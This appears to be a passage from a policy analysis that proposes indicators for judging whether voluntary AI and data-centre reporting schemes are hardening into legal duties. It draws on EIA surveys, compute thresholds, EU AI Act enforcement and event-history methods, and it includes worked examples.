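Total capacity is the hardest figure to find. The Congressional Research Service relies on a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report for its figure on American data centres' electricity use, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) has acknowledged that no source measures this use comprehensively. If operators report 8,000 megawatts and the true total is 10,000, coverage is 80 per cent, but someone who estimated the total at 12,500 would calculate it as 64 per cent.

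The numerator and denominator must also use the same definition of a data centre. In the September draft of the American energy law BAAJA, the rules on transmission prices set no minimum size, while the rules protecting other customers from higher bills applied only from 20 megawatts. Legal 500 warned that a project could fall within one definition and outside another.

Coverage also depends on who receives the figures. Nearly all the projects in the Texas audit answered the grid operator, ERCOT, but fewer than 1.5 per cent had agreed to publication by early December. KEDT reports that ERCOT plans a January 2027 release of the individual answers it has permission to publish, which will give a better figure for public coverage.

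Detail and frequency should be considered together because an authority can shorten a form but collect more answers by sending it more often. A 40-question form sent every four years requires an average of ten answers a year, while a 20-question form sent every year requires 20. According to Voltgrid News, EIA describes its proposed data-centre survey, Form EIA-872, as part of a move from surveys every few years to annual ones. However, the form will add no required answers if answering stays voluntary.

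EIA's published list of its surveys is a good source for several of these measures because it gives each form's frequency, number of respondents and legal basis, and whether answering is compulsory. It also includes duties that a count of current reports would miss. For example, EIA designed Form EIA-1 as a standby survey of factories' coal supplies, which would become compulsory and weekly once a supply disruption began. Such a form covers no one in normal times, but an authority can start it quickly.

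If a reporting scheme expires without renewal, or if each renewal removes questions, that is evidence that compulsion is receding. An approaching end date is not enough, because the authority may routinely renew the scheme. In August 2025, for example, the EIA proposed extending its ten electricity surveys for another three years, with changes (EIA, 2025).

Who can access the reports and what they may be used for are mainly measures of function creep, not hardening. They still matter to a firm, since a report that the police can read is riskier to file than one that only statisticians see. An observer should record them alongside the score on the scale of compulsion without adding them to it.

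### Tests, releases and incidents

For deployment reporting, the measures have to compare what developers release, test and suffer with what the law obliges them to disclose.

| Indicator | Formula or count | Data source | Reading if compulsion is growing | Reading against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share under a legal duty | Major releases that a duty covers ÷ all major releases in the year | Release announcements, estimates of training compute, statutes | Rises because of a new or wider law | Falls, or rises only because models get larger |
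| Reporting deadline | Hours allowed between discovery and report | Statutes and codes | Gets shorter, or applies to more kinds of incident | Lawmakers lengthen it or narrow the definition |
| Cost of declining | Chance of a penalty × its size + value of lost benefits | Penalty clauses, contract terms, past cases | Rises | Firms refuse and lose nothing |
| Audits performed | Completed outside audits ÷ audits due | Company reports and auditors' statements | Rises under a legal requirement | Audits fall due and nobody carries them out |
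| Enforcement actions | Requests, investigations, orders and fines, each counted separately | Official decisions and court records | Authorities move from requests to orders and fines | Cases close without action, or courts annul them |

"Major release" needs a definition that doesn't depend on a legal threshold. If it meant "a model above 10^26 FLOP", California's law would cover every major release by definition. An observer could instead count the most capable model that each of the ten largest developers released during the year as a major release.

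The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the European threshold but only three above California's, so fewer than one in ten of the models above the European threshold also exceeded California's. The true share may be higher, since these counts are outside estimates.

The cost of declining to report is easiest to estimate when the law sets a maximum fine. If a developer puts the chance of a 300 million dollar European fine at 5 per cent, the expected cost of not reporting is 15 million dollars. In California, where the maximum fine for a single violation is 1 million dollars, the same chance gives an expected cost of 50,000 dollars.

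Companies that decline to sign a pledge face no fine, so the pressure to sign depends on what they lose by staying out. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting on the September accord but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If federal agencies started to favour signatories when buying AI, the accord would move from step 2 to step 3 for companies that wanted the contracts. If non-signatories lose nothing, the accord has stayed voluntary in practice as well as in law.

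Audits are hard to count because the accord sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's audit might examine every dangerous ability of a model, while another's might check only that a committee met. A useful count would include only audits for which the auditor's name, tests and access have been published. If all six signatories have an audit due in 2027 and two meet this standard, the count is two out of six.

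### From questions to fines in Europe

Enforcement actions need to be counted separately, as Europe's recent dealings with AI developers show. The European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, so it no longer relies only on what developers tell it.

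In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the summer's breaches as a test of the new powers, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed Euronews' report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions about the incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, discussing the questions with journalists in Lisbon, said that the first actions were always requests for information and that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her account suggests that "investigating" in the October reports meant asking questions, and that no formal case was open. By early November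 there had been at least two rounds of requests and no known order or fine, which is more enforcement than a year earlier but not enough for step 5.

Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. This suggests another measure:

incidents that the developer reported before they became public ÷ all known incidents

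If an authority learns of seven incidents from developers and three from newspapers, the developers' share is 70 per cent. A low share may mean that developers are hiding incidents, but Virkkunen said that they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The share also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered, so it is likely to make the scheme look better than it is.

### Coverage that grows under an unchanged rule

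Suppose a developer's largest training run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its largest run grows fivefold every year. A law covers runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. The time until the developer comes under the law is

t = ln(threshold ÷ current run) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Here the threshold is five times the current run, so t = ln 5 ÷ ln 5, or one year. If runs grew fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler estimated, they would reach the threshold in about 14 months.

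The same growth can bring a whole industry under a law. The next table follows five invented developers whose largest training runs grow fivefold a year. Run sizes are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold of 10^26 FLOP appears as 10.

| Developer | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 0.9 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| E | 11 | 55 | 275 |
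| Coverage | 20% | 60% | 100% |

Coverage rises from 20 to 100 per cent without a new vote by legislators. More firms are under compulsion than before, including developer A, which has a new legal duty after two years. But the law hasn't hardened, because the duty was at step 4 from the start and developer E already had to obey it. An observer who counted each newly covered firm as a hardening of the law would wrongly conclude that politicians were becoming stricter, when only the models had changed.

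When the law and the models change in the same year, a two-step calculation can separate their effects. Suppose legislators lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year. All five developers are then at or above it, so coverage has risen from 20 to 100 per cent. Under the old threshold, it would have reached 60 per cent. Growth in training compute therefore accounts for 40 percentage points of the rise, and the lower threshold for the other 40. Lowering the threshold tightens an existing duty, so that half of the rise isn't hardening either.

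The EU's duties for high-risk systems will spread in a similar way. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Special rules apply to public authorities. Coverage will start low and grow as companies replace or redesign old systems, without further EU decisions.

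### How coverage can fall

Coverage can also fall while the threshold stays the same, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if a model needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today, a developer could train an equally capable one for 6 × 10^25 FLOP eight months later. California's main duties would apply to the first model, if its developer earned enough, but not to the second, even though any danger from the models' abilities would be the same.

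Developers use most of these savings to build more capable models, so training runs have kept growing. Coverage will fall only if efficiency improves faster than developers' ambitions grow, or if many smaller developers catch up with last year's leaders at a fraction of the cost. In that case the law would still cover the largest developers, but a smaller share of all capable models.

A training compute threshold also excludes the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model. A model can often give better answers if it works on each question for longer. At about two operations per active parameter, a model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it processes a trillion tokens a day, it uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 250 days.

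Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, two-thirds of it in a single training run above California's threshold. The next year it uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP, but its largest training run takes only 9 × 10^25 and the rest goes to inference. Its total compute has doubled, but the share the law covers has fallen from two-thirds to zero. An observer who tracked only the legal text would miss this drop because the text hasn't changed.

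This shift affects electricity reporting less, because a chip draws power whether it is training a model or running one. If training coverage fell while reported electricity use rose, that would suggest, though not prove, that developers had moved their effort to inference.

### A rate of hardening

To find out whether voluntary schemes are becoming compulsory faster than before, an observer can compare the number that become compulsory per scheme-year in different periods. A scheme-year is one voluntary scheme observed for one year. Each scheme is counted until it becomes a legal duty, it closes, or the study ends. An invented sample of 12 schemes illustrates the count.

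| What happened | Schemes | Years each was voluntary | Scheme-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a legal duty | 6 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 22 |
| Still voluntary when the study ended | 4 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 28 |
| Closed | 2 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | | 60 |

The rate of hardening is

h = changes ÷ scheme-years = 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1 a year

If the annual rate h stays constant, the chance that a scheme hardens within t years is 1 − e^(−h × t). With h at 0.1, the chance over five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. Multiplying 0.1 by five would give 50 per cent, which is too high because fewer schemes are left to harden each year.

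The four schemes that are still voluntary are unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored. They may become compulsory next year or never, but the calculation has to include the 28 scheme-years they have already spent as voluntary schemes. Counting only the six schemes that became compulsory would give 6 divided by 22, or 0.27 a year, which is a chance of about 74 per cent over five years. This would almost double the estimate.

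The figure of 39 per cent applies only to schemes that stay open, since a closed scheme can't become law. Schemes in the sample close at a rate of 2 in 60, or 0.033 a year. Allowing for closures, a new scheme has about a 36 per cent chance of becoming law within five years.

Six changes are also too few to give a precise rate. If the changes were independent, the usual 95 per cent range would be about 0.04 to 0.22 a year, which means a 17 to 66 per cent chance of hardening over five years. An observer couldn't tell from this sample whether hardening was unusual or normal. Even a large change in the rate could be luck, so comparing the years before and after 2026 would take many more schemes.

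The changes are probably not independent either, since legislators copy one another, as they did with the American state laws on AI. Suppose three of the six changes in the sample came from states that copied one bill, and these three schemes had been voluntary for 3, 3 and 4 years. Without them, 3 changes remain in 50 scheme-years, which gives a rate of 0.06 a year and lowers the five-year chance from 39 to 26 per cent. Neither figure is correct on its own, but the difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on one bill.

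### Counting repeals as well

A rate of hardening covers only movement upward. An observer also needs the rate at which legal duties end, which is the number of repeals divided by the years that the duties were in force. Suppose 4 repeals occur in 80 duty-years, a rate of 0.05 a year. If schemes move back and forth at these rates, the share that is compulsory settles at

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05) = two-thirds

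Even if voluntary schemes became compulsory at twice the rate that duties ended, compulsion would grow at first and then level off. To show that everything eventually becomes compulsory, one would therefore need evidence that governments hardly ever repeal such duties. At least one duty, the American order on training compute, was short-lived.

Postponements fit neither count, since a duty that hasn't begun can't end, but an observer can record their length. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500 notes that the EU blamed late technical standards and slow national authorities, and chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards being ready. The law that made these changes also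 added prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, so recording only the delays would give a one-sided picture.

### What to compare with

Political scientists have used this kind of calculation to study why governments adopt laws. In *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990), Berry and Berry estimated how an American state's circumstances affected its chance of adopting a lottery in each year that it didn't yet have one. A state was more likely to adopt a lottery if its neighbours had one, if its finances were weak, or if it was an election year. The method, called event-history analysis, also uses data from states that never adopted a lottery, because each year without one counts as evidence.

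Shipan and Volden's *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006) examined whether city smoking restrictions made a state law more likely, by building momentum, or less likely, by relieving the pressure for one. Much the same question applies to voluntary AI schemes and compulsory rules. The paper found that city restrictions did make state laws more likely, but that this depended on how professional the state's legislature was and how strong its health campaigners were. A single average rate across states would have hidden this variation, and the same may be true of AI schemes that face legislators with different levels of expertise.

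There are too few AI cases for such a detailed analysis. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for every factor in the model, so a sample with six changes is too small for even one factor. Researchers could add older schemes from pollution, aviation and data protection, but AI schemes may become compulsory at a different rate from any of these.

The rate also needs to be compared with the rate for similar activities that never had a voluntary stage. Suppose laws are passed in 10 out of 100 activity-years without a voluntary scheme. That is 0.1 a year, the same as with schemes, so the schemes would have made no visible difference. If the comparison rate were 0.04, laws would be arriving two and a half times as fast where schemes existed, but the threat of a law might have prompted the schemes.

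Timing can also distort the comparison. Suppose people first worry about an activity in 2020, firms start a voluntary scheme in 2023 and a law follows in 2025. The first three years count toward the group without a scheme, and only the last two toward the group with one. Counting all five years toward the second group would underestimate how quickly laws follow a scheme. The count should start from a public event that both groups share, such as the first official inquiry.

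### Four tests for 2027

General rates will take years to become reliable, but four decisions in 2027 can give earlier evidence. Each test below ends on 31 December 2027.

| Question | Counts for growing compulsion | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Does Form EIA-872 become mandatory? | The budget office approves it with a compulsory response | It approves a voluntary form, or EIA abandons the survey |
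| Does Congress codify the September accord? | A federal law requires developers to have at least one of the accord's four layers of controls and audits | No such law passes |
| Do states enforce their AI reporting duties? | A state obtains a penalty or court order under one of these laws | Congress or a court overrides a duty, or a state repeals or postpones it |
| Does the EU fine a developer of general-purpose AI? | The Commission imposes a fine for breaking the AI Act | No fine, especially if the Commission closes its inquiries or a court limits the Act's reach |

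When the White House budget office decides on a survey form such as Form EIA-872, it publishes the decision and classes responses as voluntary, required to obtain a benefit, or mandatory. These classes correspond roughly to steps 1, 3 and 4 on the scale, so the result of this test is unusually clear. If the office hasn't decided by the end of the year, the result is a delay, which is weak evidence against growing compulsion. If it makes the form mandatory, the result will need to be reassessed once EIA knows how many data centres answered.

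To count as codifying the accord, a law has to resemble it. If Congress required a licence for advanced models and ignored all four layers of the accord, compulsion would grow, but the law would not codify the accord. An act that passed in 2027 and took effect in 2028 would meet the test, although the score would stay at step 2 until the duty applied.

The White House pledge on power costs is a recent precedent. Companies first signed it in March 2026, and President Trump signed BAAJA on 3 December. The September draft of that law would have stopped utilities from passing the cost of serving large data centres on to other customers. If the final version kept this rule, the pledge became law in nine months. But this single precedent is weak evidence about AI safety, because rising electricity bills had angered voters in both parties.

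Published odds can help measure the threat of legislation, but they should be treated with caution. The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that the investment firm TD Cowen put BAAJA's chance of passage at 25 per cent after the November election, down from 40 per cent. Congress passed the law within weeks. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 25 per cent chance should happen a quarter of the time. An observer would need many such forecasts to judge whether the firm's estimates are reliable.

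**State duties.** In January 2027, New York will become the second state able to penalize missing reports. According to ECO, Virkkunen said several American states were already investigating. An investigation doesn't meet the test, because it can end without a penalty. An absence of penalties would be hard to interpret, because there may be no violations to punish.

A state could also win a penalty under its law and lose the law a few months later. The observer should then record both events, raising the score to step 5 and then lowering it. A single federal law could produce opposite results in two tests if it codified the accord and overrode stricter state duties. To find the net effect, an observer would compare the strictest rule that applied to each developer before and after the federal law.

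**A European fine.** Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale. A binding restriction would move the duty to step 5 without a fine, so it should count as growing compulsion even though it wouldn't answer the question in the table.

Enforcement of earlier European laws suggests how long a first fine may take. Under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology platforms, the Commission fined Apple and Meta about 13 months after the main duties began. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, the Commission fined the social network X after about 27 months. If it took as long from August 2026, the first fine would come in September 2027 or November 2028. A year without a fine would therefore be only weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant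 to punish developers.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that compulsion in AI is growing and that it isn't, and puts the chance of a European fine in 2027 at 30 per cent if it is growing and 10 per cent if it isn't. A fine would raise the observer's confidence in growth from 50 to 75 per cent. The absence of a fine would be weaker evidence, lowering that confidence only to about 44 per cent, because the observer thought a fine unlikely in either case.
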